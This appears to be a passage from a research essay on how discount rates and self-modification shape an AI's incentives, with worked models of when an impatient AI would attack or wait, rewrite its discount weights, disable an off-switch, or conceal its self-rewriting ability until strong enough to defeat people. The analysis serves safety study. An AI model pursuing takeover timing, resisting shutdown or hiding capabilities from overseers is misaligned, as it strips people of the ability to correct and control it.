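| 183 days of building | 183 | 183 | 1,830 |

Faster thinking makes the first plan worthwhile for the AI that discounts by calendar time. It doesn't change that plan's value for the AI that discounts by computation, because the plan still takes as many steps. The second plan is no longer worthwhile for that AI, because the 30 days of building now last 300 half-lives. A designer who wanted impatience to survive a speed-up would therefore do better to make the AI discount by computation, especially if a takeover would need factories, robots or people's cooperation.

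However, self-improvement involves more than running faster. A better algorithm might find the same plan in a tenth of the steps, which would bring the first plan down to 18 half-lives whichever way the AI discounted. A thousand copies of the AI could divide the thinking, so each would take only a small part of the steps. To prevent this, designers would have to count the steps of all the copies together.

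Discounting by computation also gives the AI a reason to pause. If it orders a factory and suspends itself until the factory is ready, hardly any computational steps pass, so a year's delay barely reduces the value of the reward. Even a very impatient AI could carry out a slow plan this way, if nobody interfered while it was suspended. Designers could prevent this by making calendar time count toward the discount whenever the AI is idle.

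### Attacking now or waiting for better odds

An AI that expects to become more capable must also decide when to act. In the earlier example, an AI whose chance of winning tripled over ten steps waited only if its γ was above about 0.9. If self-improvement tripled that chance in a single step, any AI with a γ above about 0.33 would wait. Impatience brings an attack forward, but fast improvement gives even a fairly impatient AI a reason to wait until it is more likely to win.

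Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of failing at first, and that chance halves every D days as the AI improves. Success brings a fixed prize and failure brings nothing. Ignoring what it earns while it waits, an AI with a half-life of h days does best to attack when its chance of failure has fallen to D/(D + h). If the chance is already lower than that, it should attack at once.

| Half-life | Failure halves every month | Failure halves ten times as fast |
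|---|---|---|
| 1 week | attacks now, 30% chance of success | waits 4 days, 70% |
| 1 month | waits 15 days, 50% | waits 9 days, 91% |
| 1 year | waits 97 days, 92% | waits 19 days, 99% |

The AI with a half-life of a week attacks too early and will probably fail if it improves slowly, but if it improves fast, it waits four days and will probably succeed. The AI with a half-life of a year is likely to win in either case, but fast improvement leaves people 78 fewer days to notice the danger. Fast improvement therefore makes it less likely that an impatient AI's failed attack will warn people in time.

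A risk of shutdown, like the presence of rivals, would make all these AIs attack earlier. An AI with a one-second half-life would attack immediately unless its odds of winning improved within seconds, but only if victory would benefit it within about 100 seconds.

People face a similar choice about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026) compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under his models, which account for progress in safety and the discounting of later benefits, among other things, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases the best course is to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of particular people, though, and someone who also counted the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent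 might want to wait longer.

### Has self-sustaining acceleration begun?

How soon an AI could grow fast enough to overcome its own impatience depends partly on how strongly AI is already speeding up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes progress accelerate without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

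They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. Research improves algorithms, better algorithms raise capability, and more capable AI adds to research. By their estimate, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, after a 16-point rise on the index since early 2025. That is about 9% a point, a little over half of what the feedback loop would need to sustain itself.

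Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the present value. They note that one of Anthropic's models made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Shortages of computing power or data, or political opposition to data centres, could hold the loop back. Their evidence suggests that acceleration had not become self-sustaining by September 2026, but it does not rule out a change soon.

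Investment is worthwhile for an impatient AI if its resources double within its half-life, and steady growth can achieve that without self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total number of AI chips doubles about every seven months and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling every seven or eight months. Growth would have to be about 18 million times faster to make investment worthwhile at a half-life of one second. But an AI with a half-life of a year would already do better to invest if it could earn returns like these. These figures describe a whole industry with outside investors, so a single AI might earn much less.

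Cunningham and colleagues also think that progress may accelerate first in narrow areas such as software and mathematics, where an AI can easily check its own results. This would speed up the computational parts of a plan long before the parts that need factories. An AI with a half-life of a day might then find it worthwhile to break into other computers for their processing power, while a takeover that depended on new factories would still take too long to be worthwhile.

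## An agent that can rewrite its own discount function

An AI that could improve itself quickly might also be able to edit its own discount function. Readers of the proposal for an AI with a one-second half-life disagreed about what it would do with that ability. One expected any capable AI to notice and remove an artificial limit that got in the way of its goals. The proposal's author replied that the discounting was part of the goal. Patience would bring the AI more results later, but an AI that wants results now gives those little weight.

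Each of them could be right about a different kind of AI. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, point out that designers might include a discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. If an AI's real goal is long-term and its short planning horizon is such a shortcut, more computing power gives it a reason to plan further ahead. But if the discount is part of what the AI maximises, greater intelligence only helps it maximise the same discounted goal. Whether it would then keep its discount function depends mainly on the function's shape.

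### Why an exponential discounter would keep its rate

Suppose an AI with γ = 0.5 can choose at every step between 10 paperclips immediately and 15 one step later. The 15 count as 7.5, so it takes the 10. It then considers raising its γ to 0.9 from the next step onwards. Its later self would count the 15 as 13.5 and wait for them. But the AI evaluates the change using its current γ, so 10 paperclips at the next step count as 5, and 15 a step after that count as 3.75. The change would lose it the equivalent of 1.25 immediate paperclips on that choice and 2.5 over all its future choices.

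Lowering γ to 0.1 would also be a mistake. The later self would then choose 10 paperclips immediately over 25 one step later, but the present AI prefers the 25. An exponential discounter's later self already makes the choices its present self prefers, so changing γ cannot improve those choices and may make them worse.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that a perfectly rational agent keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of changing them and judges those effects by its present utility function. Tětek and colleagues note that the result holds at any discount rate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent also keeps its discount function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Without that condition, a myopic agent with γ = 0 might change its goals arbitrarily, because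 it expects neither gain nor loss from anything after the present step.

An AI would behave very differently if it judged each change by the discount function it would have afterwards. A reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so this AI could multiply its score by fifty by raising its γ from 0.5 to 0.99, without making any more paperclips. Everitt and colleagues call such agents hedonistic and prove that they do modify themselves. The prediction that an AI will keep its impatience therefore depends on which discount function it uses to evaluate its future.

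Even an ordinary exponential discounter can gain from becoming more patient if others can see the change. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent with γ = 0.3 defects even against permanent retaliation. Partners who know this will defect too, so the agent gets 1 per round, worth 1.43 in total. If it could visibly and permanently raise its γ to 0.9, both sides could cooperate and it would get 3 per round, worth 4.29 in total at its original γ. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a similar case, in which an AI makes itself dislike giving in to blackmail so that others have no reason to try it.

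The theorems don't cover such cases. Tětek and colleagues, for example, assume that a self-modification has no direct effect on the outside world. If people would deal only with far-sighted AIs, an impatient one might make itself patient in response, which would also remove a restraint on its resisting shutdown. Competition could have the same result without any AI changing itself, if developers kept replacing impatient systems with patient ones that achieved more.

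### How a hyperbolic discounter becomes patient

A hyperbolic discounter has more reason to rewrite its weights than an exponential one, because its later self can overturn its plans. For example, an agent that on Monday values Wednesday's reward at 10 and Tuesday's smaller reward at 8 will plan to wait for Wednesday's. On Monday, it would give up as much as 2 to stop its later self from taking Tuesday's reward instead.

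Miller and Yampolskiy show how an AI could do this by editing its utility function. The AI starts by maximising the sum of U(r_t)/(1 + t) over all future periods, where r_t is the amount of resources it uses t periods from now and U is the utility it gets from them. It then changes the weights to

1 / (1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the change. Each date now keeps the weight it had on the day of the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the two rewards still count as 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

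This edit also makes the agent steadily more patient. At m steps after the change, a reward one step away is worth (1 + m)/(2 + m) times as much as the same reward now, and the half-life is m + 1 steps.

| Steps since the change (m) | Weight of the next step relative to now | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 step |
| 9 | 0.91 | 10 steps |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| 999 | 0.999 | 1,000 steps |

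An agent that never makes the edit stays in the first row forever. An agent that does make it cares, at that moment, twice as much about the present step as about the next one, but almost equally about the 99th and the 100th. The edit preserves that near-equality, so when the 99th step arrives, the agent still cares almost as much about the 100th. For an AI that acts once a second, the half-life of its discounting would be a day after one day and a year after one year. The AI would become this patient even though it made the edit purely to serve its impatient preferences, and tests on the first morning would give no hint of it.

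We don't know how likely an AI is to start with such preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This assumes that all discount functions are roughly equally likely. Exponential discounting, which is time-consistent, is the standard assumption in AI, as Tětek and colleagues note, so the functions that programmers choose deliberately will mostly be consistent. However, an AI might not end up with the preferences its programmers intended.

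### Reasons not to make the change

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might leave its inconsistent preferences alone, at least at first. One is that its designers may have blocked changes to its utility function. Another is that the AI may not want to change, either because it dislikes altering itself or because it accepts a conflict between its goals. They compare accepting such a conflict to most wanting to marry a very charitable person while knowing that such a spouse will often put strangers first. Someone in that position might not want to give up either the attraction or the displeasure at coming second.

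The AI might also control its later self by cutting that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that the later self follows the old plan because it expects to make a worse decision on its own. This works only if the AI can specify in advance what its later self should do in nearly every situation. It is also hard to combine with rapid self-improvement, since the AI would be making itself less capable.

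An AI under human control might delay rewriting its discount function because a sudden change in its behaviour would reveal that it can rewrite itself. It would rewrite the function once it was strong enough to defeat people. Preference reversals during testing are therefore weak evidence that an AI cannot remove them.

During an intelligence explosion, an AI might postpone editing its preferences, because even an edit lasting a few nanoseconds would delay its capture of the universe's resources. Since the universe is expanding, every delay puts some of those resources permanently out of reach. But once the AI faced an important choice that its later self would otherwise overrule, it would probably accept the delay and make the edit, so people could not count on the postponement lasting long enough to help them.

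The last reason is that the new weights depend on m, the time that has passed, and under relativity, clocks run at different rates if one is moving very fast or is near a black hole. A later self that disliked the old plan could travel to change m. An AI might also send a copy of itself to another star. If 99 steps had passed at home and only 9 for the copy when it returned, the two would have half-lives of 100 and 10 steps, and might disagree about how to use their resources. An AI that stayed on Earth could ignore relativity, but it would still need a clock that nobody could tamper with.

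### The long tail and the off-switch

A hyperbolic agent can have a strong reason to defend itself even if it never edits its discount weights, because the weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. The expected value of its future is about 4.65 with the risk and infinite without it, so in principle the agent would give up any finite reward to disable its off-switch. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 is equally impatient about the next step, but would give up at most 0.02 of a step's reward to do the same.

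The infinite value is misleading in practice, however. If the future lasts a billion steps, the hyperbolic total is only about 21, and the agent would give up at most 17 steps of reward to be safe. The exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would give up 49.75. The hyperbolic agent would give up that much only if the future lasted about 10^23 steps.

The slow decline matters much more if the prize is enormous. A takeover that yields 10^30 paperclips after half a year has practically no value now to an exponential discounter with a one-second half-life. A hyperbolic discounter that also halves a reward's value after one second values it at about 6 × 10^22 paperclips now. The rule that an AI will ignore a takeover more than a hundred half-lives away therefore holds only for exponential discounting.

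A hyperbolic agent may nevertheless keep putting off resisting. Suppose disabling the switch carries a penalty equal to 10 steps of reward, doesn't interrupt the agent's work, and protects a future of a billion steps. Resisting now is worth about 11.3, compared with 4.65 for never resisting. But resisting seven steps from now is worth about 18.8, because the agent now gives the penalty only an eighth of its full weight, and the risk of being shut down in the meantime is only about 7%. After seven steps, the agent faces the same comparison and postpones again.

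Miller and Yampolskiy describe the same pattern in people who don't realise that their preferences are inconsistent. Someone who would rather play video games today and clean their room tomorrow may feel the same way every day. An exponential agent in Saklakov's model never postpones resistance like this. In the example above, the hyperbolic agent postpones whenever disabling the switch means giving up more than about 0.4 of a step's reward.

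If the agent can edit its weights, it stops procrastinating. It locks in today's preferences, so its later self will carry out the plan and disable the switch in seven steps. An agent that foresaw the endless postponement but couldn't edit itself might resist immediately, since it values resisting now at 11.3 and postponing forever at 4.65. So a hyperbolic agent that looks harmless in tests may become dangerous if it gains the ability to rewrite itself or learns to predict its own behaviour.

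### How well an impatient agent would guard its impatience

An exponential discounter has a reason to keep its discount rate, but the reason is weak if the discounter is impatient. Suppose an upgrade has a flaw that, after ten steps, will make everything the AI does worthless by its present standards. The loss is γ^10/(1 − γ) steps of reward, which is about 90 steps at γ = 0.99 and 3.5 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.002 at γ = 0.5. The AI with γ = 0.5 would accept the upgrade for an immediate benefit worth a hundredth of a step's reward, even if it knew about the flaw. It would be more careful about a flaw that took effect at the next step, because it would then lose one step's reward.

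Tětek and colleagues consider an AI whose choices fall short of the best possible by at most a small amount ε, measured in steps of reward. If it can rewrite itself freely, the version running at step t may fall short by as much as ε/γ^(t−1), up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ), where it has lost everything it could have achieved. The bound grows because a loss at step t has a weight of only γ^(t−1) at the start, so a later disaster can be a minor mistake by the AI's original standards.

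| γ | Everything there is to lose | Step by which the AI could lose it all, if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps of reward | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 918 |

These are worst cases, and they assume that the AI can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. But the decline could be fast enough to worry anyone who makes an AI impatient for safety and still cares what it does later. By contrast, an AI that makes perfect choices but has the wrong discount factor does not get worse over time. It stays as impatient as its designers made it, and self-modification adds nothing to the loss.

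A careless upgrade might alter the AI's time preference. Over many upgrades, such accidents could make an AI patient even if each upgrade, before any checks, was equally likely to raise or lower γ. An impatient version would make little effort to stay impatient, but a version that had become patient by accident would have much more reason to check that the next upgrade kept it patient. Suppose, for illustration, that each upgrade has a 1% chance of making an impatient AI patient, and that a patient AI's checks reduce the chance of it becoming impatient again to 0.01%. An AI that starts out impatient then has a 63% chance of becoming patient at some point within 100 upgrades, and in the long run it will be patient about 99% of the time. Rapid self-improvement would fit those 100 upgrades into much less time. People would have to measure the AI's time preference after each upgrade, because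 an impatient AI would have little reason to do so itself.

An agent may also face some pressure in the opposite direction. Bostrom notes that an agent might delete part of its utility function if the resources needed to store or process that part outweigh its likely benefit. For an AI with γ = 0.5 that can earn at most 1 per step, all the rewards twenty or more steps away are together worth at most about two millionths of one immediate step's maximum reward. The AI might save computing power by ignoring them. It would then have no reason to pursue a plan whose only rewards were that far away, even if the plan required no sacrifice.

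An advantage of weak goal protection is that people can correct the AI more easily. If they wanted to replace its goals from the next step onwards, an AI with γ = 0.5 would agree in exchange for one step's reward, while one with γ = 0.99 would want 99 steps' reward. Unfortunately, criminals and other AIs could get the more impatient AI to agree for the same small reward.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the usual argument that a rational agent will protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by abandoning its goal. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to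 achieve it, and by the time it would fail, it no longer has the goal.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She will neglect the wall on the second day, but by then she will no longer want to paint it. The critic argues that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep the goal to get one.

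Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that an agent normally has to preserve the means to its ends, but that the goal itself is an exception, because losing it never makes the agent fail at a goal it has at the time. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it ever experiences a failure. This answer seems right for an agent that chooses by comparing the outcomes of its options. If Marian values the finished wall at 10 and loses 1 by pressing the button, pressing it is the better choice by her present goal as long as her γ is above 0.1. If her γ is lower, she will let the goal lapse, but ordinary impatience is enough to explain that.

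Other readers thought the argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. An AI that counts only the paperclips produced by its current action won't care whether that action also turns it into a cake maker. An AI that plans even two steps ahead has a reason to avoid the change, unless its new goal would lead it to take the same next action. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant because he and his colleagues are asking what rationality requires, not predicting what any agent will do. He agreed that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

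Most of the practical prediction holds even if abandoning a goal is never strictly irrational. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its desires, even if those desires are selected at random.

For time preference, the dispute matters most in the hyperbolic case. If Southan and colleagues are right, a hyperbolic agent may let its later self overturn its plans without being irrational, so rationality does not require it to edit its discount weights. Miller and Yampolskiy hold that an agent cannot find those later choices acceptable, because any choices it found acceptable would already match its present preferences. Whichever view of rationality is right, an AI that scores whole plans by its present discount weights will act as Miller and Yampolskiy expect.

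### Whether reflection would remove impatience

An intelligent AI might also conclude that caring less about the future is a mistake. Critics of pure time preference regard it as discrimination, since a family without clean water suffers just as much next year as this year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, preventing one person's torture today would be as important as preventing the torture of about 131 people a century from now. Applying the same rate to the past would make one death in 1600 as bad as about a billion deaths today, which hardly anyone believes.

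Interest rates are poor evidence of pure time preference, although defenders reply that people's borrowing and lending at interest shows that they do discount. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. At 5% interest, even a perfectly patient person will value 100 today and 105 in a year equally, because either can be exchanged for the other.

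The case against pure time preference is strong when weighing people's welfare, but it is much less clear that this case would change an AI's behaviour. An AI that wants paperclips soon could agree that suffering next year is as bad as suffering now and still have no motive to become patient, because it does not care about suffering. On David Hume's view of motivation, which Bostrom discusses, beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

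Parfit held that desires can be rationally criticised, and considered a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a similar disagreement about whether a madman ought to intend the means to whatever he wants. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to, but on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to, because what he wants isn't worth pursuing. Someone who accepts a value-based theory might say that an impatient AI has reasons to care about the future whatever its utility function contains.

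Bostrom does not need to settle this disagreement, because an AI could be intelligent in his sense and still be insensitive to reasons of Parfit's kind. Even if some moral facts motivated anyone who fully understood them, an AI might be unable to understand them fully and still be extremely capable at everything else. This seems correct as a claim about what is possible, but it leaves open whether the methods people use to build intelligent systems also tend to make them responsive to moral arguments.

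A wish for consistency would not make preferences more reasonable either. Parfit's man is indifferent to next Tuesday's pain until Tuesday comes, and then he cares about it normally. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he would want to reverse that choice. If he could edit his preferences on Monday, he would have a reason to make himself indifferent on Tuesday too, so that he sticks to his plan. The edit would remove the conflict between his Monday and Tuesday preferences by making the strange one permanent. A hyperbolic agent that edits its discount weights becomes patient only because it already weighted distant dates almost equally.

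Self-improvement limits which combinations of intelligence and impatience are likely to arise. Bostrom allows that a mind able to modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. A very impatient AI has a milder version of this problem, because it would put little effort into improvements that took a long time to bring benefits. People could still make it highly intelligent, but an AI that became highly intelligent mainly through its own long-term efforts would probably have been fairly patient from the start.

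Reflection would matter more for an AI whose goal refers to what is right, or to what people would want after careful thought. Such an AI would treat its initial discount rate as a guess, and would have a reason to lower it if it encountered a good argument against pure time preference. Bostrom notes that an agent can have final goals about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.

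An AI that copied people's time preferences might also change, but for a different reason. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that it could inherit human inconsistency. If it began with hyperbolic weights measured in years and then made them consistent, its half-life would be one year at first and 51 years half a century later. The people it had copied would presumably be as impatient as ever, and the AI might be unwilling to spend on them what it was saving for later.

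## Impatience that comes from poor foresight or expected shutdown

An AI whose goal doesn't discount the future may still act impatiently, because it predicts distant outcomes badly or expects people to switch it off before those outcomes arrive. Economists call this as-if discounting, and greater intelligence would probably reduce it.

### How poor foresight looks like impatience

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes an agent that cares equally about every date but cannot see distant outcomes clearly. It values a future outcome by running a mental simulation that is right on average but contains random error. In the paper's main case, the variance of this error grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also has a prior, which is what it expects of outcomes of that kind before it simulates a particular one. In the simplest version, the prior has a mean of zero.

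The agent combines the simulation and the prior, and gives each a weight proportional to one over its variance. If the prior has variance V and the simulation error gains variance N per day, the share of the weight that goes to a simulation of an outcome t days away is

(1/Nt) / (1/Nt + 1/V) = V / (V + Nt) = 1 / (1 + at), where a = N/V.

Suppose V is 100 and N is 10, so a = 0.1. For an outcome 30 days away, the error variance is 300, and the simulation gets a quarter of the weight. If the simulation gives a value of 40, the agent's best estimate is 10. Since the simulations are right on average, the agent will on average value an outcome really worth 40 at only 10. This is hyperbolic discounting, although the agent has no preference for earlier rewards. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a discount function to the agent's choices would recover the same curve and could easily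 mistake it for a preference.

Better forecasting flattens the discount curve. An agent that averages ten independent simulations cuts the error variance to a tenth, which reduces a from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the weight of day 30 from 0.25 to 0.77.

| a, per day | Weight of day 30 | Weight of day 365 | Delay at which the weight is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 10 days |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 100 days |
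| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1,000 days |

How quickly an agent becomes more patient as its forecasting improves depends on how its errors grow with delay. Gabaix and Laibson show that as-if discounting is exponential only if the error variance grows exponentially, which they consider an extreme assumption. But small errors do multiply in some systems, such as the weather. Suppose that, in such a system, the weight an agent gives to future outcomes initially halves with every ten days of delay. Cutting the error variance tenfold would raise the delay at which the weight is one half from 10 days to only 35, and cutting it a hundredfold would raise it to 67. An AI might therefore become very far-sighted about chemistry or software while remaining fairly short-sighted about politics. Rapid self-improvement could also make the world harder to predict, offsetting some of the AI's progress in forecasting.

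In another version of the model, the future consists of many separate details, and the agent has a limited capacity for working them out. More distant details take more effort. Suppose an outcome has ten relevant details and the agent can work out all ten up to ten days ahead. It then discounts nothing within ten days, but it gives an outcome at day 20 half weight and one at day 100 a tenth. With ten times the capacity, it would discount nothing within 100 days. Such an agent would look perfectly patient in a test with short delays. It would also have a reason to spend more of its capacity on high-stakes decisions, which presumably include whether to resist shutdown. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments in which people chose more patiently when the stakes were large.

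### What a short-sighted AI would still defend

Poor foresight may do very little to discourage self-defence, because the agent pulls its estimates towards its prior mean, which need not be zero. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the prior mean is 1 and a = 0.1. An outcome worth 3 appears, on average, to be worth 1.5 when it is 30 days away. An outcome worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, and one worth −1 looks good when it is more than ten days away.

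Suppose an AI expects to earn about 1 per step while it runs and nothing while it is off. It may have no idea what it will be doing in a year, but it still expects to earn about 1 per step at every future date, so it has as much reason to disable its off-switch as a perfectly patient agent. It does undervalue plans that would turn out unusually well, because it pulls its estimate of their value back towards the usual 1 per step. Poor foresight would therefore restrain an elaborate takeover more than it would restrain simple self-preservation.

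Even the restraint on elaborate plans is unreliable, because some simulations overestimate a plan's value. Suppose a plan would lose the agent 5 now and actually gain it 10 on day 30. With V at 100 and N at 10, the agent's estimate of that gain averages 2.5. An agent with pure time preference and the same weights would always reject the plan. The agent with poor foresight would accept it in about 28% of cases, and in about 74% if its error variance fell tenfold. If many copies of such an AI ran with independent errors, some would probably carry out the plan.

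Like a hyperbolic discounter, an agent of this kind reverses its preferences as rewards approach. But it wouldn't want to lock in its earlier plans, because its later self has better information. It therefore wouldn't want to make the edit that Miller and Yampolskiy describe, in which a hyperbolic agent fixes its present weights and so grows steadily more patient, and it becomes patient only as its forecasts improve.

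### Why programmers shorten the planning horizon

Programs that plan using a model of the world have the same problem, and programmers often deal with it by setting γ lower than the task calls for. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor used to score the result from the one the program uses to plan. If the program has learned its model from limited data, planning with a lower factor can earn a better score, even when the score is calculated with the higher one.

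The reason is similar to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits chance patterns in the data. A program with γ = 0 always takes the largest immediate reward, so errors in its model of what happens next can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could turn out to be best, depending on how the world works. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and Jiang and colleagues' theorem implies that at least 256 of them could be best when γ is high enough. With so many candidates, the program is more likely to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong.

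Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size. The program learned each problem from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, and its results were scored at γ = 0.99. The best planning factor was, on average, between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the program got more data. They found the same pattern when the model was accurate but the program had too little time to explore it fully. In a game about collecting rocks, the best number of steps to look ahead increased as they let a search program simulate 5,000, 20,000 and then 100,000 possible futures before each move. More computing power can therefore lengthen a program's planning horizon even if it learns nothing new about the world.

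They also prove an upper limit on how much reward the program can lose. The limit is the sum of two parts, both of which depend on the planning horizon in steps, H = 1/(1−γ). The first part falls by the largest possible reward for every step added to H, because the program overlooks less of the future. The second part grows with H² and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If the number of candidate policies is treated as fixed, the sum is smallest when H is proportional to that square root, so a hundred times as much data would justify a horizon ten times as long. The limit is too pessimistic for choosing γ in practice. For the random problems above, it would justify looking ten steps ahead only with roughly 10,000 samples of every action in every state.

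A program can choose its own horizon by learning from part of its data and checking its plans against the rest. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. A system that set its horizon this way would become more far-sighted as it gained experience, without anyone changing its goal or intending the shift. *POMRL* (2022) reports that good prior knowledge has the same effect as more data, so an AI might carry some of its far-sightedness into new tasks.

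The change might at least be gradual. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that the number of potentially optimal policies appears to grow steadily with γ. The change might also be uneven. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a program that estimates how wrong its model is in each situation and looks further ahead where the model is reliable. Such a program has no single discount rate to measure.

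Better short-term prediction does not always produce better long-term planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of a model that predicts how a simple environment changes. The version that predicted the next step best was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. Its sharper predictions may have led the planner to choose extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to separate these explanations.

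### Intelligence and patience in people

If human impatience comes partly from poor foresight, more intelligent people should discount less. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 26 results from 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. This is weak. If both traits are normally distributed, the more intelligent of two people chosen at random will be the more patient about 57% of the time. A later review, *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, describes large studies that found correlations of 0.17 to 0.31 in the same direction, and concludes that the relationship seems stable over people's lives. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* reports that older people with lower cognitive function discounted more steeply, even after adjustment for age, sex,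 education, income and chronic illness.

These correlations don't show why intelligent people are more patient. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues call the basis of the relationship uncertain and investigate whether working memory explains part of it. Intelligent people might forecast better, resist temptation better, or know more about interest rates, which would affect how they answer questions about money.

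Experiments that change one person's circumstances are more informative. Gabaix and Laibson describe one in which people divided a tedious task between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to think first chose more patiently. In another, monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted at all in a task with similar delays that resembled foraging. A single pure discount rate could not explain both results. The monkeys probably did not understand the computer task.

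Even a much stronger correlation between intelligence and patience in humans would not establish that the same holds for machines. People differ in intelligence over a fairly narrow range, and evolution gave them broadly similar motives. Nobody has given a person a goal with a one-second half-life and then made that person a thousand times more intelligent. A programmer could do something like this to an AI, and the human evidence would then be a poor guide to its behaviour. The evidence is more relevant to an AI whose goal contains no explicit discount, and it gives some reason to expect such an AI to act more patiently as it becomes more capable.

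### Discounting for the risk of being switched off

An agent with perfect foresight may still discount a reward it might not survive to collect. As in the off-switch model, the risk compounds just as a discount does, so a perfectly patient agent with a 10% risk of shutdown per step acts as if its γ were 0.9. Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) explains that a known, constant risk leads to exponential discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that the usual discount in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, corresponds to this kind of risk.

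If the agent doesn't know the risk, its discounting is no longer exponential. Sozou averages over all the risks an agent might face and shows that for one natural distribution, with an average risk of k, the discount factor at time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). The discount rate falls over time because survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an otherwise perfectly patient AI thinks its risk of shutdown is either 1% or 50% per step, with equal probability. At first, it gives the next step a weight of 0.745. If it is still running after ten steps, it can be 99.9% sure that the risk is 1%, and it gives the next step a weight of about 0.99.

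Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove something similar about AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to what happens next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and show that the agent becomes more confident of its survival over time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reply that it is just as natural to interpret the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. On that reading, the apparent expectation of death would be a form of poor foresight.

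Impatience caused by expected shutdown is much worse for safety than pure time preference, because the agent can remove the cause. Each agent in the table gives the next step a total weight of 0.9, so they would all make the same choices between ordinary rewards at different dates. The last two columns use the earlier off-switch model, in the version where resisting doesn't interrupt the agent's work.

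| Pure discount factor γ | Risk of shutdown per step | Highest cost worth paying to remove the risk | Chance of success needed if resisting is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | no reason to resist |
| 0.909 | 1% | 1 step of reward | 91% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 10 steps | 50% |
| 0.999 | 9.9% | 990 steps | 1% |

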